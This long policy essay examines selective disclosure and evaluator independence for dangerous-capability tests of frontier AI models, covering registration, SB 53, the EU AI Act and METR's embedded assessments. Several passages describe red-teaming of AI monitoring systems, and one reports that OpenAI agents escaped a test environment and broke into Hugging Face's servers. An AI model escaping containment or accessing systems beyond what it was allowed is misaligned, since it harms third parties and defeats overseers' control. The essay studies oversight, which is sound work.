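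The best-known evidence that registration helps comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the main American register opened, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Neither industry sponsorship nor a change in the use of placebos explained the drop. About half of the later trials did find a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which researchers might have presented as the main result before registration was introduced.

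This is an observational comparison of two periods, so other changes could account for some of the 49-point drop. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which leaves less for a new drug to add, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. But the drop is very large, and the number of trials that succeeded only on a secondary outcome is what one would expect if researchers had been choosing outcomes late before registration.

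Later studies found that many researchers don't follow the rules. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were legally due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% within the one-year deadline and 64% at any time. The government could impose large daily fines but had not yet done so. Registering a trial's plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it, either. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their original plans and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to deserve a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the letters.

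STREAM contains a modest version of registration. For full marks, a developer must say which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it committed to that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. In one of STREAM's examples, the developer declares beforehand that it will treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A developer could also declare in advance how it will count refusals, a choice that determined whether GPT-6 Astra passed one of its biology tests.

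Registration is easier to evade for AI evaluations than for most medical trials. A developer can run a multiple-choice exam in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the plan. Nobody could do that secretly with a heart trial, which takes years and involves thousands of patients. Registration would work best for slow and expensive tests such as uplift trials, or where an outside evaluator keeps the questions until the plan is on record. For quick tests, a standing commitment to run the same set on every new model is probably more useful than a fresh plan each time.

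### Box-ticking, hazard and cost

Critics of checklists expect developers to fill them with sentences that only sound informative. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed a test's answer key, rather than how the developer made the test. They also had five people grade two system cards with a late draft of the criteria, then rewrote the criteria in response. Reed and colleagues applied the finished standard to three system cards and found gaps in all of them, but they still had to rely on judgment. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, then all three authors met to resolve disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Researchers can work this way, but a regulator that wants to fine a developer for a missing detail will need clearer rules.

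The danger that disclosure will help attackers is easier to deal with. Under STREAM, a developer may leave hazardous details out of the public report without losing points, provided that it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement about them. The developer can also black out the dangerous parts of an example question, leaving enough for readers to judge the difficulty. The arrangement depends on the independent body having time to review the details properly, because a statement confirming only that it received them would be worth little.

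Testing without safeguards creates its own hazard, because someone could steal the helpful-only version of the model. Bowen and colleagues think strict security and limited access can manage it. The added risk is smallest for developers that already make such versions for their own tests.

It is harder to judge how much staff time disclosure would take. McCaslin and colleagues say they wanted to add little to the work of running a rigorous test, and that a few sentences will satisfy many of the criteria. But a system card may describe a dozen tests, and its writers often have only days. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about forms in general, because forms duplicate work and few people have filled them in. Their alternative is software that collects results and test settings from existing public sources. Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5%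 of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

Reuel and colleagues studied benchmarks of all kinds, not just those for dangerous capabilities, but their figure still helps the case for compulsory disclosure. Software can collect only what somebody has published, and years of voluntary formats have left most of the settings unpublished. A few extra weeks of staff time seems a weak reason for a company that spends billions on a model not to explain whether the model can help make a weapon. The cost argument is much stronger for small developers, but the American laws described below require risk summaries only from large ones.

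### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, but they do not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

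The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The Act gives little detail, but the safety chapter of a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers of the riskiest models can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

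| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report risk results | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators | Same | A full report on the model's risks, including the test results and methods |
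| To whom | The public, by the time of release; risks from internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence | The public, by the time of release; risks from internal use go to the Department of Financial Services in confidence | The Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release; the public gets a summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Same | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires; for the public, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information |
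| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Bad results | Included in principle, but only in summary | Same | All relevant results go to the AI Office; the public version is high-level |

The table omits some details that affect how much a Californian developer can hide. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, requires a summary of "the results of those assessments" and makes no exception for bad ones. A developer that ran five biology tests under its safety framework and described only the four with reassuring results would probably break the law. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

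The duty covers only assessments made under the developer's own framework. If a research team tries something outside the framework and gets an alarming score, the developer doesn't clearly have to report it. The law doesn't specify how long a summary must be, and it encourages developers to follow industry best practices but doesn't require them to. Developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which makes their promises more credible but gives them a reason to promise less. This is a variant of the worry that disclosure duties discourage testing.

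A Californian developer that redacts something must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, so readers can at least see that something is missing. The developer must also keep the full version for five years, but the law gives no official the job of comparing the two versions. The law does protect employees responsible for assessing risk if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger, and their reports may be the most likely way for anyone to discover a hidden result.

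New York's public reports will be identical in content to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The two laws differ mostly in supervision. The amended text from the New York State Senate creates a special office, funded by the large developers, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The department can also make rules, and could perhaps use that power to specify what a proper summary contains. But legislators dropped the independent audits required in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so officials will often have only the developer's own account.

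Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough for risks of this size. The size of the fines supports that view. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe these summaries, while a European fine for a company with €10 billion in yearly revenue could reach €300 million.

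The European code also comes closest to the proposals above. It requires a comparison between the model's risks with safeguards and its fully elicited abilities, much as Bowen and colleagues wanted. Developers must explain how they elicited and scored the model, and give the AI Office at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples are chosen at random, since a developer picking its own could pick dull ones. The main weakness, from Cotra's point of view, is that nearly all of this goes to officials, and outside scientists see only the summary.

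Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 by its own terms doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, but thought the elections could lead to a federal standard.

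Federal officials already have one older tool, the power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The inquiries don't show that either company misled anyone.

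Under the FTC's long-standing policy, an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. This might well cover a developer that boasted of a model's safety and hid a test showing the opposite, though probably not one that said nothing about safety. The silent developer could also argue that customers don't choose a coding tool for its knowledge of biological viruses. But the FTC can demand internal documents, as New York's attorney general did in the Merrill case.

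## The case for separating evaluators from the developer's business

A disclosure rule can only reveal results that exist. A tester who suspects that better tools and more attempts would produce an alarming score can choose not to try them. The developer can then follow the rule by fully and honestly reporting a half-hearted test, including, as STREAM asks, that it tried no major variations.

Evaluation results can be biased in favour of a launch without anyone meaning to mislead. If a team gets a surprisingly high score on a hacking test two weeks before a launch, it will look for leaked answers and grading errors, as it should. After a surprisingly low score, it has less reason to look for a broken tool that might have held the model back. Suppose mistakes in the two directions are equally common, and the team catches 80% of those that make the model look too dangerous but only 40% of those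 that make it look too safe. Then 20% of the first kind and 60% of the second remain, so the uncaught mistakes favour the launch by three to one.

People who find this worrying want to change who does the testing. At a Stanford workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that much of the relevant information is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. However much a developer publishes, somebody it doesn't employ will have to look at the rest on the public's behalf. (Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would do this auditing, so they have an interest in the answer.)

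### Separation inside the company

The mildest form of separation leaves testing with the developer but changes whom the testers report to. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, describes the usual arrangement, in which internal teams assess what a model can do and then how well the safeguards work, and outsiders may support either stage "where appropriate". How far readers can trust those internal teams depends largely on who hires them, sets their pay and can overrule them.

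If the head of testing reports to the executive in charge of the launch, that executive can settle any argument about a borderline score. The head of testing could instead report to the board of directors or a separate oversight body. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that serious concerns from outside evaluators go to such bodies if the company doesn't resolve them, and gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples. It also recommends making a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. The company's own testers could use the same routes.

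Pay is harder to separate from the developer's business, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. Suppose a tester owns $2 million in shares, and an honest rating would delay the next model and reduce the company's value by 3%. The tester would lose $60,000 by giving that rating. A cash salary with no launch bonus would remove most of this conflict of interest, though it would probably make good engineers harder to recruit.

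Somebody also has to review the report before release, if only to remove dangerous details, and the reviewer can soften its findings at the same time. Readers of Merrill Lynch's research could not have spotted the change in the GoTo.com forecast without the earlier draft. A developer that wants people to believe its system cards could keep the testers' last draft and let an outsider compare it with the published version.

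These measures are cheap and keep the testing with the people who know the model best. But the company that sets up an independent team can also reorganise it, and the team's budget still comes from selling models. Brundage, Charnock and their colleagues therefore focus mostly on outside evaluators.

### What makes an outsider independent

Many developers promise outside testing in their safety frameworks but leave themselves the choice of whether to do it. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI's framework promises it "when available and feasible", and those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind "as appropriate". Even when the testing happens, the developer may pay for it, limit what the evaluators see and decide whether to release the results. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of evaluation organisations behind the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations, has endorsed assessments inside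 developers' offices and set out minimum conditions for their credibility.

The most common worry is that an evaluator that lives on fees from developers has the same conflict of interest as a bank analyst. The problem gets worse if the developer can try several evaluators and use the one it likes. Suppose a model is borderline, and any competent evaluator has a 70% chance of calling it dangerous. If the evaluators' judgments are independent, a developer that privately consults three of them has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of getting at least one reassuring verdict. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

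Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund that all the leading developers would pay into, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator's income would then no longer depend on pleasing one company, although it would still come from the industry.

METR, the non-profit that has done much of the outside work described below, takes no fees. It is funded by donations, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. According to its description of itself, METR does accept access and free use of models from developers, and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

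An evaluator's shares in a developer are easier to deal with than the fees the developer pays it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The company's own testers could hardly meet that condition, since the company pays their salaries.

A financially independent evaluator can still be useless if it sees too little. Most outsiders have tested models through an external connection, much as a customer would. This may be enough to learn whether a model can answer questions about viruses, especially if the developer supplies a version without safeguards. But it reveals little about what the developer's own staff found or how the company uses its models internally. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who do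 similar risk work. Under their proposal, the developer could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would have to give the evaluator.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, the best existing work reached Level 1, and Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. A competent outside evaluation could therefore still miss a result that the developer was trying to hide.

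The right to publish is the part of separation that most directly affects selective publication. If a developer can veto a report after reading it, the public sees only the reports that the developer is willing to release. The evaluator knows this while writing, so the veto can influence the report even if the developer never uses it. A power to redact is narrower, but a developer that can remove any sentence can remove the evidence and leave an unsupported conclusion.

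Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact only information that meets a narrow definition of sensitive. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions. It would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the developer would then have to say publicly which recommendations it accepted. Brundage and colleagues would accept the public getting a summary or a redacted version, provided the board, the executives and in some cases regulators get the full report.

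Finally, the developer may end the contract early. Even a promise of extensive access can be worth little if the developer can cancel as soon as the evaluator finds something. A clause allowing the evaluator to announce that it had lost access, and at what stage, would help, because readers could then draw their own conclusions from the lack of results. Without such a clause, readers cannot tell a cancelled evaluation from one that never happened, and in Dye's model this kind of doubt lets firms hide bad news.

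### How the terms changed, 2025 to 2026

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Later, in October 2025, it published a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Anthropic supplied all the private evidence METR used for the review, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees.

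METR then ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 on the risk that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) might act against the companies using them, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company shared its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and filled in a detailed questionnaire, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary. METR wrote a private report on each company, which the company could redact. The companies received the final public report about a week early but couldn't block it. However, any company could have withdrawn before approving its material, and METR would have treated it as never having taken part. METR may have needed to offer this to get four competitors to join, but it means readers can't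 tell whether any other company joined and then withdrew.

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access, usually in the developer's offices. The second followed an accident at OpenAI, which disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

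In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators continuing access, and Sam Altman later made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves open who pays the evaluators, what they see and what they may publish.

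Anthropic settled some of those details for itself on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and internal tools, with access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the rules on publication. Anthropic gave up any veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

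Two of the pieces that METR published on Anthropic in the following weeks show how much the terms still varied.

| Work or proposal | What the evaluator sees | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, spring 2026 | Internal models and questionnaires | Can redact its private report or leave silently, but can't block the public report |
| Review of a section of Anthropic's August risk report, published 20 October 2026 | The internal report only | Can veto the review or redact any part of it |
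| Anthropic's policy of 15 October 2026 | Much the same as internal risk staff | No veto; redactions in narrow, preset categories |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | "High-access" | Can redact any non-public information, but METR can disclose that it has |
| Recommendation of Charnock and colleagues | The same as internal risk staff or senior alignment researchers | Narrow redactions; the evaluator keeps editorial control |

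The work published on 20 October had started before the new policy. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic asked for no redactions, and that they changed minor wording and some points of method but none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

The November assessment is harder to reconcile with the policy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and Anthropic used that right heavily. This is much broader than a short list of categories. The assessment may have had its own terms, or the categories may be broader than they sound. METR could at least tell readers how much was missing and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

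Anthropic's terms with evaluators did tighten. Evaluators went from reading what the company gave them to working inside it. Anthropic could once veto their reports, but now it can only make redactions, which METR can point out. The change is much less clear for other developers. Most of this work also concerned the control of AI agents, not tests of biological or hacking ability. However, the terms aren't specific to agents, and a biology evaluator could ask for the same ones.

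### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a lot by talking to staff, so it matters whether staff can talk to them safely. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised some doubt about whether they can.

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang was a programme manager. A week later the three published a four-page letter.

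*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what each of the three said about why they were fired. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason orally, not in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. The stated reason for firing Wang was opening an executive's email. Wang said that the company had granted that access for recruiting and that the IT department hadn't acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Their letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also deny in the letter that they leaked to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They write that they fear the company may use the dismissals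 to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it hasn't published the details.

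An outsider can't tell who is right. A company that gives evaluators access still needs rules about what employees may share, and an employee could break them in a job that involves talking to METR. Only Korbak reported a reason that involved METR, and it was about how the communication was done, not that it happened. The feared break with METR hadn't happened by 22 October, when METR published results from three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system, although the testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

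The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right. An employee who has read about Korbak and doesn't know which rule Korbak broke will probably say less to the next evaluator, and may say only what a lawyer has approved. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This is welcome, but it won't protect someone whose manager later thinks they shared too much. SB 53 protects risk staff who go to California's attorney general, but it probably wouldn't cover a frank conversation with a private non-profit. The written terms of an assessment could state what employees may tell the evaluators and bar the company from punishing anyone who stays within those limits.

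### Objections and replies

Outside evaluators may not have enough people to do the work. Six METR employees are supposed to keep up with Anthropic, which employs thousands. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

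Brundage and colleagues reply that the auditing profession can grow. They propose a programme to accredit auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Setting these up would take years, while new models come out every few months. In the meantime, it seems sensible to concentrate scarce evaluators on the few companies and tests that matter most.

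Developers also worry about leaks. METR has worked with five large AI companies, so a thief who got into its systems might learn about several competitors at once. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it counts both incidents as near misses and has spent more on security since.

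METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they discuss it by codename. Working in the developer's office also helps because confidential material can stay on site, although evaluators may see unrelated material there. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out and making them wait before they join a competitor. Banks and nuclear plants also have secrets, and they accept inspectors on their premises.

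Another objection is that the engineers who trained a model know its quirks and can often get more out of it than an outsider can, so an independent test might produce a lower score than an honest internal one. This is a good argument against taking testing away from developers altogether, but few supporters of separation want that. An outsider can take the developer's advice on elicitation and keep control of the method, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can also find problems that the developer has missed. In its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found several weaknesses that nobody had known about.

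Cotra's more basic doubt is that auditors have no settled standard to audit against. There is no accepted way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a developer may have trained its model to do well on the available benchmarks. This is less of a problem for dangerous capability evaluations, where developers have at least described thresholds and what counts as a high score. But whether the testers tried hard enough is still a matter of judgment, and two honest auditors could disagree.

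The hardest objection to answer seems to be that evaluators depend on developers for models to evaluate. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that offends two or three of them may have little left to evaluate, even if donors pay all its bills. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that METR is too small for the job and too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR also has authority over Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic allows it.

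Gyges is right about the authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can dismiss METR. METR can still put some pressure on Anthropic. A developer that threw out its evaluators after announcing them so publicly would attract a good deal of suspicion, and METR told readers in November that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. That kind of pressure works best on a company that cares about its reputation for safety, and probably not at all on one that never invited evaluators in.

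For such a company, only a law would help. The European code of practice already requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois' SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. A developer could dismiss an auditor it disliked, but it would have to find another. Because it would still choose and pay the auditor, it could still shop for a friendly one. Charnock and colleagues propose eventually letting evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, which could act on them whether or not the developer wanted to hire the evaluators again.

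## Is the public record of AI evaluations skewed?

Developers leave a great deal out of their reports, and the errors and vague phrases that outsiders have found mostly make models look safer than the full evidence would. This is far from proof that developers run dangerous capability evaluations and hide results they dislike. Most of the evidence also comes from the few companies that let outsiders look.

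### What developers gain from each kind of score

A low score on a dangerous capability evaluation lets a developer release a model sooner and with cheaper safeguards, but a high score can help sell the model if the dangerous ability is also useful. A security firm would pay for a model that finds flaws in software, while few customers would pay extra for one that can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. One would therefore expect developers to be tempted to understate their biology results, but to have reasons to either understate or overstate their hacking results.

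The temptation to withhold results also depends on where the model stands relative to a capability threshold. Once OpenAI had decided to treat GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, it had very little to lose by publishing every bad score at that level. A developer has much more to lose when its model is just under a threshold and one more bad score might push it over.

A company's political interests can also push its reported results up or down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Evidence that Anthropic's own research is speeding up supports that argument, but it also brings the company closer to thresholds in its safety policy, which gives it a reason to report a smaller number.

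Economists who looked for bias in stock research had an easier job, because a company that issues shares nearly always wants a better rating. In AI, an observer has to work out which result the developer would prefer for each test.

### Tests that developers may never have run

The biggest gaps are between companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what seven developers had published about their leading models.

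| Developer and model | Length of system card or technical report | Pages on severe risks | Biology and chemistry tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 122 pages | 36 | Scores published |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 pages | 16 | Scores published |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 pages | 8 | Scores published |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 pages | 1 | Mentioned, without scores |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 pages | 0 | None reported |
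| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 12.5 pages | 0 | None reported |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No system card found | 0 | None reported |

Page counts are a crude measure, since a developer can be evasive in a long report or frank in a short one. The last column is more informative. Three of the seven developers reported no biology or chemistry tests, and Meta said only that it had done some. DeepSeek and Zhipu may well have run none, but readers can't be sure, and in Dye's model that doubt lets firms hide bad news.

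The gaps also skew the whole record. Anyone who uses published scores to judge how dangerous AI models are will find plenty of data from Anthropic and OpenAI, but none from the companies that may have taken the least care.

Even careful developers mostly test for dangers they have already thought of. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' plans for managing severe risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 25% on having outsiders check or contribute to their test methods.

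These scores rate written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a developer may do more or less than its document commits it to. They also warn that they judged whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that the scoring was partly subjective. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can at least check them.

Anthropic, which had the highest overall score, has made some choices that outsiders question. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the company left cyber risks out of the main dangers covered by its August 2026 report. Mowshowitz understands the reasoning that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks that in practice the report needs to address cyber risks. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency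 concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. The institute might have found nothing new, but anything it would have found is now missing from the public record, without Anthropic having to suppress any scores.

### How hard the testers tried

A few cases from 2025 suggest that developers' own tests understated what their models could do. When Anthropic tested two of its Claude models on part of a set of AI research tasks, the older model scored 0.21 and the newer one 0.24. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the older model was about ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't explain why they differed so much.

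Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it later recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Both numbers were correct, but the second is probably closer to what a determined user could achieve. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a user who can easily recognise a good answer has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting one within ten attempts.

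These cases, like the virology test on which OpenAI's o3 only tied with o1, all understate the models' dangerous capabilities. However, critics picked them because they were striking, and nobody has much reason to look for a test on which a developer tried too hard. The cases show that weak elicitation can change results a lot, but not how often it happens or whether anyone intended it.

Developers' promises about elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities, vary widely. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for describing several ways to do it, and Anthropic and Microsoft 75% each. Five of the 12 developers got 0% because their documents didn't mention that a test should match what a real attacker could do. Testers at the low-scoring companies may still know this.

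### Reports that are thin, late or missing

Reed and colleagues scored three of the most detailed system cards of spring 2025 against the STREAM checklist for biology and chemistry tests. They chose companies that had promised to test for dangers in these areas, and they showed their draft judgments to the companies' safety teams before finalizing the scores. A report could meet at most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria, because some are alternatives to one another.

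For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic at least partly met no more than 11 of the 23 criteria on any test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 that applied to its test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on its long-form biology questions. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 on any test. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met.

None of them provided the remaining seven items. No developer printed an example question from any of the tests, or said concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Without example questions, readers can't tell how hard a test was. Failing to say what would disprove a conclusion is more worrying, because the developer can then interpret almost any score as acceptable.

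The other omissions look more like habit than strategy. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, and Anthropic and OpenAI did the reverse. Leaving out the human scores made Gemini look less impressive, and therefore safer, but it's hard to see what Anthropic or OpenAI could have gained by leaving out margins of error. STREAM didn't exist when the developers wrote these reports, and three reports are a very small sample.

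Developers also differ in how much they promise to publish. On the transparency of evaluation results, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64% each, and Google DeepMind 43%. The lowest score was 0%. Google DeepMind said it aimed to tell governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety, but it didn't commit to telling the public. It still published Gemini's results, so a low score doesn't mean that a company publishes nothing.

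In Stelling and colleagues' study, all 12 developers scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. At the time, none of them had given written assurance that it would allow an unfavourable outside report to be published. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's embedded team.

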